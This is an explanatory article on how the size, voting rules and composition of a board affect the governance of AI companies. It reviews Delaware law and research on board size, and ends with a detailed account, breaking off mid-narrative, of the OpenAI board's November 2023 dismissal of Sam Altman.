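# Board size and the resilience of AI company governance to leadership change

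## How a board holds power over an AI company

A board of directors holds legal authority over a company. Its members choose the chief executive, can dismiss them, and decide questions too large to leave to management. At a company developing advanced AI, those questions can include whether to release a powerful model or keep an earlier promise about safety. The number of directors, who appoints them and how they vote determine how few people can change the company's direction.

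An abrupt reversal is a sudden change of leadership or course that a few people make without wider consent. The AI industry's best-known example came in November 2023, when four directors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Resilience is a company's ability to keep its commitments and decide soundly when its leaders leave, lose their posts or change their minds, and it includes the ability to remove a leader who should go. A larger board can protect against abrupt reversals by requiring more people to agree to them, but under the usual legal rules it does so only some of the time.

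### What directors decide and who chooses them

OpenAI and Anthropic, like many American companies, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law supplies most of the rules for their governance. The central rule is in section 141 of the state's General Corporation Law (Delaware Code, *Board of directors*), which places a company's business "under the direction of a board of directors". Executives run the company from day to day, while the directors appoint and monitor them and approve the largest decisions. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, a ruling of Delaware's specialist business court, Laster (2026) repeated the common view that a board's most important task is hiring, monitoring and firing the chief executive.

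The State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way* that some major transactions, such as mergers and the sale of the whole business, also need the shareholders' consent. For nearly everything else, judges defer to the directors under the business judgment rule. A court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless someone disproves one of those points, the court asks only whether the decision was rational, so judges rarely overturn a bad decision that a board made with good intentions.

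In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director at any time, with or without a reason. *OpenAI and the Value of Governance* (2023), by the shareholder-advisory firm Glass Lewis, describes the usual arrangement as a chain in which managers handle operations, directors oversee the managers, and directors represent the shareholders.

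One way companies can weaken shareholders' power to replace directors is with a staggered board, whose members serve overlapping terms of several years so that only some are up for election each year. Delaware law allows the board to be divided into up to three groups, so a dissatisfied majority of shareholders normally needs two annual elections to replace most of the board. By default, shareholders can remove these directors early only for cause, such as serious misconduct.

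Dual-class stock gives shares in the same company different numbers of votes, usually to keep founders in control. The Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* permits this by allowing shares to have full votes, limited votes or none. A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes to elect and remove directors however everyone else votes. Delaware uses a wider definition for deals in which such a person has an interest. Someone with a third of the votes who also manages the company can count as controlling if the combination gives the same practical power as a majority.

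An independent director is not an executive and has no material tie to the company, under whichever definition the company or its stock exchange uses. The label is less useful for judging a director's ties to whoever put them on the board. Under section 144 of the same Delaware law, being nominated by someone with a stake in a deal is not, by itself, evidence that a director has a conflict.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Delaware law gives their role to the nonprofit's members, if it has any, and in many nonprofits the directors are the only members, so they choose their own colleagues and successors. A management scholar writing for Digital Planet, a Tufts University site, says such a board owes obedience to the organisation's mission, care in making decisions, and loyalty, which means that directors avoid or deal with conflicts of interest. The board can hire and fire the chief executive,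 just as a company board can. In 2023, OpenAI had a nonprofit board in charge of a profit-seeking business. Investors could not vote the directors out, and Glass Lewis pointed out that the board was not accountable to Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into the business.

A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Shareholders still elect the directors, though the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, may let the holders of one class of share elect some or all of them.

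### Counting the votes

A quorum is the smallest number of directors who must take part for a board decision to be valid. By default under Section 141, the quorum is a majority of the total number of directors, and a motion passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it. A company can raise either number. Its bylaws (its internal rules) can also lower the quorum to as little as one-third of the seats, unless the certificate of incorporation prohibits this.

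When every director attends, a majority is four votes on a six-seat board, five on a nine-seat board and six on a ten-seat board. Fewer votes are needed when only a quorum attends. A nine-seat board, for example, may act with five directors present and three in favour.

| Seats on the board | Default quorum, and votes needed if all attend | Votes needed if only that quorum attends | Votes needed at the lowest quorum bylaws can set |
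|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 (of 2 present) |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 (of 2 present) |
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 (of 3 present) |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 (of 4 present) |

Expanding a board from six seats to nine raises the number of votes needed to act at a full meeting from four to five, but lowers the required share of the board from two-thirds to five-ninths. The number needed at a thinly attended meeting stays the same. A nine-seat board with the lowest permitted quorum can act on two votes, fewer than a six-seat board needs under the default rules.

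The minimums make action look easier than it is. Three directors cannot form a quorum of five alone, so two colleagues must also attend, even if they vote against the motion. Opponents who know about the motion in advance can attend in large enough numbers to outvote it, or stay away in large enough numbers to deny a quorum. Abstaining also helps them, because the law requires a majority of the directors present, not of the votes cast. With five directors present, a motion with two votes for it and none against fails. A tie on a board with an even number of seats also defeats the motion, which gives the existing leadership a small built-in advantage.

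A board's quorum depends on its total number of seats, including vacant ones, as Laster (2020) explained in *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*. George Farley was the last director left on a three-seat board when he issued himself 25 million shares and a salary of $150,000 a year. The quorum was two, so he had no power to do either, although the court left open whether it might validate the acts afterwards. But the remaining directors, even if there is only one, can rebuild the board by filling the vacancies with people of their own choosing. Farley had asked at least six people to join him, and all of them declined. If one had accepted, the two of them would have made a quorum.

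The number of seats can change too. The bylaws of Farley's company let the board set it by resolution. A majority with that power can create new seats and fill them with allies, or abolish seats that opponents might win. Courts review such moves. *Shrinking Board Causes Sizable Tension*, by the law firm McCarter & English, describes a case in which Ionic's directors cut the size of their board and then failed to prove in court that they had a valid reason.

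A certificate of incorporation can give some directors more votes than others, in which case a majority means a majority of votes, not of directors. A board can also delegate most of its powers, though not the power to change the bylaws, to a committee of as few as one director. By default, a committee of three can act when two members are present and both agree.

### Meetings, written consent and surprise

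Directors can act without a meeting by signing a written consent, but only if all of them sign. If only four of six directors want to dismiss the chief executive, they have to hold a meeting, which the other two are entitled to attend.

Under the Delaware Code's *Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting* (2021), shareholders with just enough votes to pass a measure can do so in writing, without a meeting or prior notice, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. One person with 51% of the votes can therefore replace an unstaggered board in a day.

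Because of this difference, a chief executive who is also the controlling shareholder can remove the directors first if they warn of a plan to dismiss him. The 2013 trial opinion in *Klaassen v. Allegro* concerned a chief executive with a majority of the voting power who challenged his dismissal without warning and lost. The law firm Potter Anderson reports in *Klaassen v. Allegro Dev. Corp* that Delaware's Supreme Court found no breach of the notice rules, because the directors had acted at a regular board meeting, for which directors need no notice.

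At a special meeting, which is called for a particular occasion, a board majority can fail to remove executives if the notice misleads other directors. *Bait and Switch Board Meeting Notice Renders Officer Removals Improper* (Walter, 2025) describes a case in which three directors on a five-member board voted to strip the other two of their executive posts. The notice complied with the bylaws, but the agenda listed a discussion of "recognition and role expansion" for one of the two. The court called this a bait-and-switch and left both in office. They could not have won the vote, but Delaware law gives every director a right to fair notice and a chance to argue.

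The law is a little less settled on how much a board must tell a controlling shareholder in advance. Adlerstein, a founder, held over 70% of his company's votes when his two fellow directors secretly arranged to remove him and to sell shares in a deal that ended his control. A Delaware court reversed his removal in 2002. Laster argued in 2026 that the decision was wrong, and that later Delaware Supreme Court rulings leave only a ban on deceiving fellow directors. In 2021, however, that court treated the Adlerstein case as one about deception and did not reject it.

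### Two ways a board can fail

The cases show two opposite failures: a few people can reverse a company's direction too easily, or nobody can remove a leader who should go.

QLess, a software company, was a nearly pure example of the first. Its board had five seats and four directors: the founder Alex Bäcker, who had recently lost his job as chief executive, his father, an investor's appointee and an independent director. In November 2019, the day before a regular meeting, the independent director resigned. That left three directors, just enough for a quorum on a five-seat board, and two of them were the Bäckers. According to the trial opinion, published by the Delaware Courts, Alex Bäcker opened the meeting by announcing his 2–1 majority. He then fired the new chief executive, took the job himself, gave an ally a board seat and rewrote the quorum rule.

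The courts undid all of it, but on the narrow ground that Bäcker had used deception. Reynolds (2021) reports in *Delaware High Court Agrees Proof of Director Deception Is Enough* that he had done nothing technically illegal. Before the meeting, however, he had implied that he supported the existing plans, and the investor's appointee attended on that understanding, providing the third person needed for a quorum. Silence at a regular meeting would not have counted as deception, though a court might still have examined Bäcker's personal interest in the outcome.

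The natural remedy for dismissal by a small group of directors is a supermajority, a required share of votes above one half, but raising that share also makes it easier for a minority to keep a leader the majority wants to remove. If a nine-seat board needs two-thirds of all its seats to dismiss a chief executive, six directors must agree no matter how many attend, and four can block the dismissal even if the other five want it. At three-quarters, dismissal takes seven votes and three directors can block it.

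Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain with about 30,000 employees, shows how long the second failure can last even without a supermajority requirement. Its chief executive, Arthur Demoulas, told directors in 2012, "There's only one boss in the company." When a new board majority fired him in 2014 for withholding information, he led an employee walkout and a customer boycott that nearly bankrupted the chain. Within months, he and his three sisters bought out the rival branch of the family, and he returned as chief executive. The sisters then held about 61% of the shares together, enough to replace the whole board. They moved slowly, hoping he would cooperate, and independent directors did not gain a majority, with three of five seats, until October 2023.

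According to ArentFox Schiff's *No Advance Notice Required*, the company suspended Demoulas in May 2025 after the three directors heard rumours of another walkout. They acted through an executive committee of themselves so that his remaining ally on the board would not hear their deliberations. They fired him that September, and Laster upheld the dismissal in April 2026. Demoulas had proved at trial that he was good at running supermarkets, but the court found that the directors had acted rationally and in good faith. Laster wrote that "only time will tell" whether they had chosen well.

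## What research on ordinary companies says about board size

For about three decades, economists have studied whether the number of directors affects how well a company does. They have mostly measured profits and share prices at companies in ordinary industries, so their findings cover only part of what matters at an AI company.

### Why more directors might decide better

The classic argument for a larger group is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote is right more often than a single voter, and it becomes more reliable as the group grows.

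Suppose a board must decide whether to dismiss its chief executive, and each director has a 70% chance of reaching the correct answer. On a board of three, all the directors are right 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and exactly two are right another 44%, so the majority is right 78% of the time. The majority is right 84% of the time with five directors and 90% with nine. If the chief executive deserves to stay, the chance of a mistaken dismissal therefore falls from 22% with three directors to 10% with nine. The extra seats help only if the directors attend. A nine-seat board that decides with a quorum of five is right 84% of the time, the same as a five-seat board at full attendance.

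The effect reverses when directors are wrong more often than right. If a question is so far outside their experience that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority on a board of three is right 35% of the time, and the majority on a board of nine only 27%.

Real directors seldom judge independently. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) point out that outside directors depend on the chief executive for information about the company, so one misleading briefing can lead all of them to the same mistake. Suppose that on half of all questions the directors follow a shared briefing, which is right 70% of the time. A board of nine is then right 80% of the time, only slightly more often than a board of three whose members always judge independently.

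Deference can eliminate the gain. The last two columns of the table assume that the chief executive has a seat and, together with any loyal colleagues, controls one vote fewer than a majority (one of three, two of five or four of nine). On ordinary questions the whole bloc follows the chief executive, who is also right 70% of the time. The bloc always votes against dismissing the chief executive, so a dismissal passes only if every other director votes for it.

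| Directors | All judge independently | Shared briefing on half of questions | Chief executive's bloc, ordinary questions | Chief executive's bloc, chance of removing a leader who should go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 74% | 78% | 49% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% | 78% | 34% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 75% | 17% |

Five directors who vote independently would be right more often than nine of whom four vote together. The percentages are only illustrations, since nobody knows how often directors are right. Some of the largest decisions also depend partly on values, such as how much revenue to give up for a safer product, and may have no correct answer for a majority to find.

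The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied groups in which several people must agree before a project goes ahead. A person who judges correctly 70% of the time approves 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If two such people judge independently and must both agree, they approve 49% of good projects and 9% of bad ones. Adding more people whose agreement is required lowers both figures further. Similarly, a larger board whose members must all agree to dismiss a leader would make fewer mistaken dismissals but keep more bad leaders.

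### Why more directors might decide worse

The case against large boards goes back mainly to two articles, one in 1992 by the corporate lawyer Martin Lipton and the business scholar Jay Lorsch, and one in 1993 by the economist Michael Jensen. Part of their argument is that larger boards are harder to coordinate. Five directors make ten pairs who may need to talk to each other, while ten directors make 45. Meetings also become harder to arrange, and each person gets less time to speak. Another part is that larger boards encourage free-riding, because each director bears a smaller share of the blame for a bad decision and has less reason to do the reading.

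In Jensen's view, large boards are easier for the chief executive to control because their members discuss management's performance less candidly, as Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells summarise it in *Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms* (1998). Jensen put the limit at "seven or eight people", in a passage quoted by Bennedsen, Kongsted and Nielsen in *The Causal Effect of Board Size* (2006). Lipton and Lorsch preferred eight or nine.

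If Jensen was right, adding directors makes it harder for a small faction to change the company's course, because the faction has to win over more colleagues, but it makes the board politer and less attentive, and so less likely to remove a chief executive who ought to go. Jensen's argument could also explain why inefficiently large boards survive, since a chief executive who benefits from one has no reason to shrink it.

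Eisenberg and colleagues also suggest that larger boards may be more cautious mainly because of who joins them, rather than how many members they have. When a board expands, the newcomers are often outsiders with few or no shares. Their reputations suffer if the company fails, and they gain little if it thrives, so they may oppose risky projects even when those projects are worth pursuing on average.

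### Board size and company value

David Yermack, a finance professor at New York University, ran the first major statistical test of whether board size is related to company value. In *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors* (1994), he examined 792 large American public companies between 1984 and 1991. He measured value by Tobin's Q, which compares what investors think a company is worth with the value of its assets. Among companies with four to ten directors, those with larger boards had a lower Tobin's Q. Beyond ten directors, Tobin's Q levelled off.

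The published version, Yermack's *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (1996), covered 452 industrial companies and reached the same general conclusion after controlling for company size, industry, insiders' shareholdings and growth opportunities. Yermack also compared each company with itself over time, which removes the influence of company traits that stay fixed. In this sample he found no consistent pattern among boards with fewer than six members. He also found that smaller boards dismissed chief executives more often, as Jensen's theory predicts.

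Eisenberg and colleagues looked for the same pattern in much smaller companies. They studied 785 randomly selected healthy Finnish firms and 94 that had gone bankrupt. The median firm had assets of about $800,000 and three directors. Firms with larger boards were less profitable relative to their industry, across boards of two to six members. Because struggling firms might add directors in search of help, the researchers also traced 423 of the firms back two years. Poor results led more directors to join and leave, but the boards did not grow overall.

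Other researchers cited the Finnish result widely, but its size was hard to believe. Bennedsen and colleagues worked out that, by the Finnish estimate, adding a fourth director to a board of three would cut a firm's return on assets (annual profit as a share of assets) by about 11 percentage points, when the typical firm's return was 13%. They traced the problem to an assumption that belonging to a business group affects a firm's board size but has no direct effect on its profits. In their own Danish data, group companies had both larger boards and lower profits, so the method wrongly treated the groups' lower profits as an effect of board size. When they applied the same assumption to the Danish companies, they also got 11 points.

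Their own study covered 6,850 small and medium-sized Danish companies. To separate the effect of board size from its causes, they used the number of adult children the chief executive had. Many of the companies gave board seats to relatives, so each additional adult child was associated with about 0.08 more directors on average. They argued that the number of children should not otherwise affect profits. That argument is open to question because, as they acknowledged, more children can also mean more family conflict, which could affect profits.

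The estimate based on children was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, though precise enough to rule out a loss of 11 points. The researchers preferred simpler comparisons because a statistical test showed no sign that these were biased. Board size made no measurable difference between three and five directors. Companies with six directors earned 1.87 percentage points less on their assets than companies with smaller boards, and those with seven or more earned 3.29 points less.

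Most studies of large companies elsewhere, including ones in Switzerland, Malaysia and Singapore, have supported Yermack's finding. But researchers found no clear relationship in South Korea, and a positive one in Australia and among American banks.

One explanation for the mixed results is that some companies need more advice than others. *Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2007) found that Tobin's Q rose with board size at complex companies and fell with it at simple ones, and that outside directors accounted for the pattern. But at companies that spent heavily on research and development, Tobin's Q rose with the share of insiders on the board, perhaps because outsiders found the work harder to understand.

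More recent work suggests that the type of complexity matters too. *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (2025), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Tim Loughran, Bill McDonald and Jun Yang, describes an analysis of more than 75,000 annual observations of American companies from 1995 to 2022. The three professors measured complexity by counting uses of 53 words, such as "lawsuit" and "derivatives", in companies' annual reports. Larger boards were still associated with lower company value on average. The relationship was more favourable at companies with complicated accounting, hedging or organisational structures, where wide expertise is useful, and less favourable at companies with complicated finances.

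Companies with a lot of legal complexity also tended to have smaller boards, perhaps because litigation is specialised and confidential, though counting words in annual reports is a rough way to measure complexity. An AI company may need advice on research, security, regulation and international business, which favours more directors. But its most sensitive decisions may depend on secrets that it wants few people to know, which is a reason to keep the board small.

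### A German law that made boards grow

Nearly all of these studies have the weakness that companies choose the size of their own boards. If a company changes the size of its board because of trouble that researchers cannot see, a comparison of large and small boards will mix up the effect of the trouble with the effect of board size. *Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) reduces this problem by using a law that forces some companies to have more directors. It provides the strongest evidence that board size itself can do harm.

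Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints, advises and oversees the management board. Since 1976, companies with 2,000 to 10,000 employees in Germany have needed at least 12 supervisory directors, and those with more than 10,000 have needed at least 16.

A company with 10,100 employees is much like one with 9,900, except that the law requires it to have four more directors. If profits are sharply lower just above 10,000 employees than just below, the larger board is a likely cause. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design. Employee representatives hold half the seats on boards of both sizes, so a change in their share cannot explain the difference.

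Jenter and colleagues studied 67 companies with between 7,500 and 12,500 domestic employees from 1987 to 2016. The median board grew from 12 directors to 16 at the 10,000-employee threshold. Return on assets fell at the threshold by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the controls and whether the sample was this group or a wider one. This was a large drop, since the average return was about 7%. Tobin's Q fell by about 0.2 from an average of 1.35.

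Some companies below the line had already chosen 16 or more directors, so the drop understates the effect on a company whose board grew because of the law. Adjusting for this, Jenter and colleagues estimated the loss at 4.9 to 6.2 points in the wider group. They warned against relying on the exact figures, because the sample was small and a company's side of the line predicted its board size only loosely.

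They then repeated the analysis at eight other employment levels where the law's requirements don't change. Return on assets did not drop significantly at any of them, and the largest decline was 0.91 points. They also checked whether companies were keeping their German workforce just below 10,000 to avoid the rule. They found no unusual cluster just below that number, and no sign that companies were hiring abroad instead.

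A second test used the introduction of the law, when companies had little time to adjust their workforces. It compared 38 companies with more than 10,000 employees with 38 smaller ones. Between 1975 and 1978, the median board grew from 13 to 20 members at the larger companies and from 9 to 12 at the smaller ones. The larger companies' return on assets fell by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points relative to the smaller companies'. The first test, which used a different method and data from a different decade, found an effect in the same direction.

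The reasons are less clear. Companies just above the threshold had profit margins about three percentage points lower, which suggests weaker control of costs. Their share prices also reacted worse when they announced acquisitions, by 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points over five trading days. Their executives were not paid noticeably more. Their chief executives did not leave less often, which fits poorly with the theory that large boards fail because they protect the chief executive.

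Jenter and colleagues could not rule out that some managers deliberately stayed below 10,000 employees. When they followed the same companies as they crossed that threshold, returns fell by only 1.2 to 1.5 points, and the change was not statistically significant. They took this, together with a larger drop among companies that had not crossed recently, as a sign that large boards do lasting harm, rather than that adding directors is disruptive. The smaller drop within companies could also mean that part of the main result reflects lasting differences between companies above and below the threshold.

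The law also made companies take directors they might not have wanted. A company that expands because it has found a good candidate may do better than one that must fill four seats. A loss caused by growing from 12 directors to 16 is also weak evidence about the effect of growing from six to nine.

### Larger boards and steadier results

Average results are little help in judging the risk of a sudden change, so studies of how widely a company's results vary are more useful. Cheng (2008), in *Board size and the variability of corporate performance*, found that companies with larger boards had steadier share returns, profits and market values. They also spent less on research and development and made fewer acquisitions and restructurings. Cheng attributed this to compromise, because a decision is likely to be less extreme when more people have to agree on it.

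This fits Sah and Stiglitz's theory, in which one person's errors have less effect when more people take part. Experiments on groups give the theory only partial support. Some have found that a group's judgment is close to the average of its members' opinions. In others, discussion made groups bolder than their members had been individually, or members kept doubts to themselves because they wanted to agree, a pattern psychologists call groupthink. A large board whose discussions led it to take a dramatic step would not have the moderating effect that Cheng described.

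Adams and colleagues studied the power of chief executives at 336 companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, between 1992 and 1999. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he had founded the company, was the only executive on the board, or combined the main titles, for example by being both chairman and president.

The clearest difference was at companies run by a founder, where monthly share returns, adjusted for the wider market, varied about 18.5% more. The difference was about 22% when the researchers measured how much each company's returns varied over the whole period. Returns varied about 4.6% more at companies where the chief executive was the only insider on the board. The researchers controlled for company size, age, debt and industry, among other things.

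The companies with the most powerful chief executives included both the best and the worst performers in the sample. Companies run by their founders had higher profits and market values on average than those run by other chief executives, so the wider variation in performance was not simply a sign of bad management. Some companies that performed terribly may have dropped out of the Fortune 500 before the sample was drawn up in 1998, which would hide some of the worst outcomes.

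Powerful chief executives were associated with more variable share returns almost only in industries where managers have wide discretion because regulation, heavy equipment and similar constraints limit them less. Whether the chief executive helped to choose new directors did not matter in any of the tests. Adams and colleagues thought it most likely that power causes variability, but companies with volatile prospects may also be more likely to keep their founders.

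### Independence and expertise

Changing who sits on a board can also make results steadier. *Board independence and the variability of firm performance* (2018) studied a new rule requiring companies to have a majority of independent directors. Share returns, profits and market values became less variable at companies that had to change their boards to comply, relative to companies that already met the requirement. The companies that had to change also made acquisitions less often. The researchers concluded that independent directors had weakened the chief executive's hold on the board and restrained risk-taking. Because a rule forced the change, its effect is easier to separate from companies' own choices than the effect Cheng measured.

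Jakob Arnoldi, Miriam Flickinger and two colleagues studied 5,562 new Danish companies. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Miriam Flickinger publishes her research in Corporate Governance* (2025), performance improved as the share of outside directors rose, up to a point, and then declined. Outsiders can challenge a founder's mistakes, but a board made up almost entirely of them may know too little about the business. That explanation would fit the finding by Coles and colleagues that research-intensive companies benefit from insiders.

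An AI company's directors may need to understand a safety test well enough to question the staff who ran it. If only one of nine directors can do that and the other eight accept that director's view, the eight add very little judgment, and the board is close to a single voter in Condorcet's terms. An executive with the right expertise could help, but would report to the chief executive, whose decisions the board is supposed to check.

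Finding enough good directors is another constraint. Research cited by Jenter and colleagues found that companies performed better when their directors became less busy with other boards. In their own sample, directors who joined after a company crossed the German threshold were somewhat busier than those already on the board, and less likely to have a doctorate or executive experience. Only 31 companies crossed the threshold from below, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

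Evidence from companies transfers poorly to nonprofit boards. Jenter and colleagues excluded nonprofits from their sample, and a nonprofit has no share price from which to calculate Tobin's Q. A low return on assets may be sensible for an organisation that exists to spend money on a mission. Free-riding could be worse on nonprofit boards, since no shareholder can replace inattentive directors, or milder, if directors join because they care about the cause, and we can't tell which from studies of companies.

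### What carries over to AI companies

These findings do not support one ideal number of directors. The Danish results show no loss between three and five directors and some loss from six upward, but those companies were mostly small family businesses. Among Yermack's large companies, value fell as boards grew over much of the range an AI company might consider, while the work on complexity suggests that a company that needs wide-ranging advice could gain from more directors. Moving from six seats to nine may therefore reduce an AI company's value little or not at all. The German evidence gives more reason to worry about boards of 16.

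Company value is also an incomplete measure of how well a board works. If directors delay a profitable AI model because they cannot tell whether it is safe, the company's return on assets will probably fall, and most of these studies would count the delay against the board regardless of any harm it prevented. Some of the weaker performance measured at companies with large boards could therefore reflect caution that outsiders would welcome. But weaker cost control and worse acquisitions, which Jenter and colleagues identified, look more like ordinary inefficiency.

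Studies disagree on whether large boards dismiss chief executives less often. Yermack found that they do. Jenter and colleagues found no clear difference, but their main sample contained fewer than 30 changes of chief executive, too few to rule out a meaningful effect. Dismissal rates also don't show whether boards removed failing leaders or made hasty mistakes, so a high rate could mean good oversight or frequent abrupt reversals.

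The research on variability is more relevant, because it concerns extreme decisions. AI companies resemble the high-discretion industries in which Adams and colleagues found the strongest effects, because the technology changes quickly and executives have wide freedom to decide what to build and when to release it. A founder in charge of such a company might therefore produce unusually good or bad results. More directors, or more independent ones, could narrow that range if they have real influence. The number of directors may matter very little if the founder can replace them. Studies of dual-class stock are more relevant to that case.

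Steadiness has a drawback, since companies with larger boards in Cheng's study also spent less on research, which is the main business of an AI laboratory. Shareholders may reasonably reject that tradeoff. An investor who owns shares in a hundred companies can accept wide swings at each of them, because the successes make up for the failures. People harmed by a dangerous AI release can't offset their losses this way, so they have more reason than shareholders to want a board that avoids the worst decisions, even if it also misses some of the best.

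## OpenAI, November 2023: four directors remove the chief executive

OpenAI began 2023 with nine directors and had six by November, when four of them dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four gave up their seats. Marissa Mayer, a former chief executive of Yahoo, was among those who thought the board had been too small. Others replied that the vote was valid and failed only because OpenAI's staff and its main investor, Microsoft, could leave. An outside review in 2024 and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, which reached trial in 2026, have produced much evidence on both arguments.

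### How nine directors became six

OpenAI's nonprofit board had always chosen its own members. According to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, tax filings for 2016 show three directors: Altman, Musk and an OpenAI employee, Chris Clark. By 2019 the board had eight, though Musk had left after falling out with Altman over the company's direction.

Three directors left in 2023. Reid Hoffman, an early investor, had co-founded a competing AI company, Inflection. Shivon Zilis worked for Elon Musk, who was starting his own AI company. Will Hurd, a former congressman, was running for president.

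That left six directors, three of them executives and three outsiders. The executives were Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The BBC, in *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, called six "an unusually small number" for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

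The directors tried to fill the empty seats but could not agree on whom to choose. The board had six members, so three votes were enough to block an appointment. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports from documents in Musk's lawsuit that the directors considered four AI safety experts: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman mostly proposed people with commercial start-up backgrounds, stalled, and contributed significantly to a deadlock.

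With fewer directors, each seat also mattered more. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo leave because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product that used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner objected that the directors had already agreed that a conflict was unacceptable only if a director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, and Quora was not training any. Brockman then gave a different reason for D'Angelo to leave. Toner came to believe that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had started supervising the company more actively.

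That October, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever says he thought the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave, and at one point supported the idea. McCauley testified that Altman had also falsely claimed she said Toner should obviously go.

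That mattered because removing a director took a majority of the board, or four of the six. Altman and Sutskever would have been two votes, Brockman would probably have been the third, and McCauley the fourth.

### What the bylaws allowed

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, contains the board's bylaws from January 2016. The bylaws capped the board at seven directors, but nine were serving in early 2023, so OpenAI had probably amended them by then. They are still the best available guide to how four directors could remove the chief executive.

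The president or any two directors could call a special meeting. Every director had to receive 48 hours' notice by telephone or email, or four days' notice by post. The bylaws required the notice to give the time and place, but not the purpose. The voting rules matched Delaware's defaults for companies, except that the quorum calculation excluded vacant seats. With six directors in office, four had to attend and as few as three could decide.

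A special meeting would have given Altman and Brockman two days to find out what was happening. Sutskever feared this, testifying that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". According to Fortune (2023), Brockman later wrote that he had not known about the meeting to dismiss Altman. If the four directors relied on a special meeting and gave Brockman, the chairman, no notice of it, they broke the 2016 rules.

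The same bylaws allowed directors to act in writing only if all of them signed. But the bylaws also made the directors the nonprofit's "members", with a role like that of shareholders, and a majority of members could remove a director in writing without telling the others beforehand. Four of the six could therefore have removed Altman and Brockman from the board first and then, as the entire board, dismissed Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent.

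That route was open to some argument because the certificate of incorporation in the same filing provides that OpenAI has no members, but it fits what happened. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document on 16 November that ended Altman's employment and named an interim successor.

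If any of the four directors had refused, the other three could not have formed a quorum on their own or signed as a majority.

### The case against Altman

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He told Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers that "planning" was the wrong word, because removing him had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the run of departures created that majority.

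In the autumn of 2023, Ilya Sutskever took his concerns to the three outside directors. At their request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to those three directors, as a disappearing email.

The outsiders already had their own complaints. Toner testified that no single event decided the matter, and described a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). The directors learned of ChatGPT's release on social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). D'Angelo heard questions at a dinner about OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and the board had to ask to learn that Altman owned it. Altman held a seat meant for a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

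Heath reports that McCauley agreed under questioning that six incidents contributed to the decision. Three were the ChatGPT release, the alleged remark about Toner and the delay in adding a safety expert to the board. The other three concerned OpenAI's internal safety board. McCauley said that Altman had wrongly told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and had not told them about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the safety board's review. She also said that he had misrepresented the legal department as saying that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need that review.

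Some of this evidence was weak. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had not spoken to the lawyer whom Altman supposedly misquoted about GPT-4 Turbo, and he did not know whether the model had gone through a safety review. The memo suggested colleagues the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever never discussed with the other directors whether to interview them. When asked why he had not talked to the people involved, he said it had not occurred to him.

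Other complaints were much better supported, because the directors had seen the events themselves. McCauley knew whether she had called for Toner to leave, and the directors knew what Altman had told them about ChatGPT and the fund. A board can reasonably lose trust in a chief executive over incidents like these even if some of the other allegations are wrong. The gaps in the evidence mattered more later, when the directors had to persuade other people.

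### From Friday to Tuesday

The board announced the dismissal on Friday 17 November. It said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered their work (OpenAI, 2023), but it gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship. The board said he would keep his job, but he resigned the same day. Three senior researchers also quit. An investor told Fortune (2023) that nobody had informed investors of the decision.

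By the next morning, according to Altman's testimony in the Daily Journal, the directors were asking him to come back. He cited this as a reason to doubt that a lack of candour fully explained his dismissal. It could also mean that the directors had seen how badly the announcement had gone and started to negotiate.

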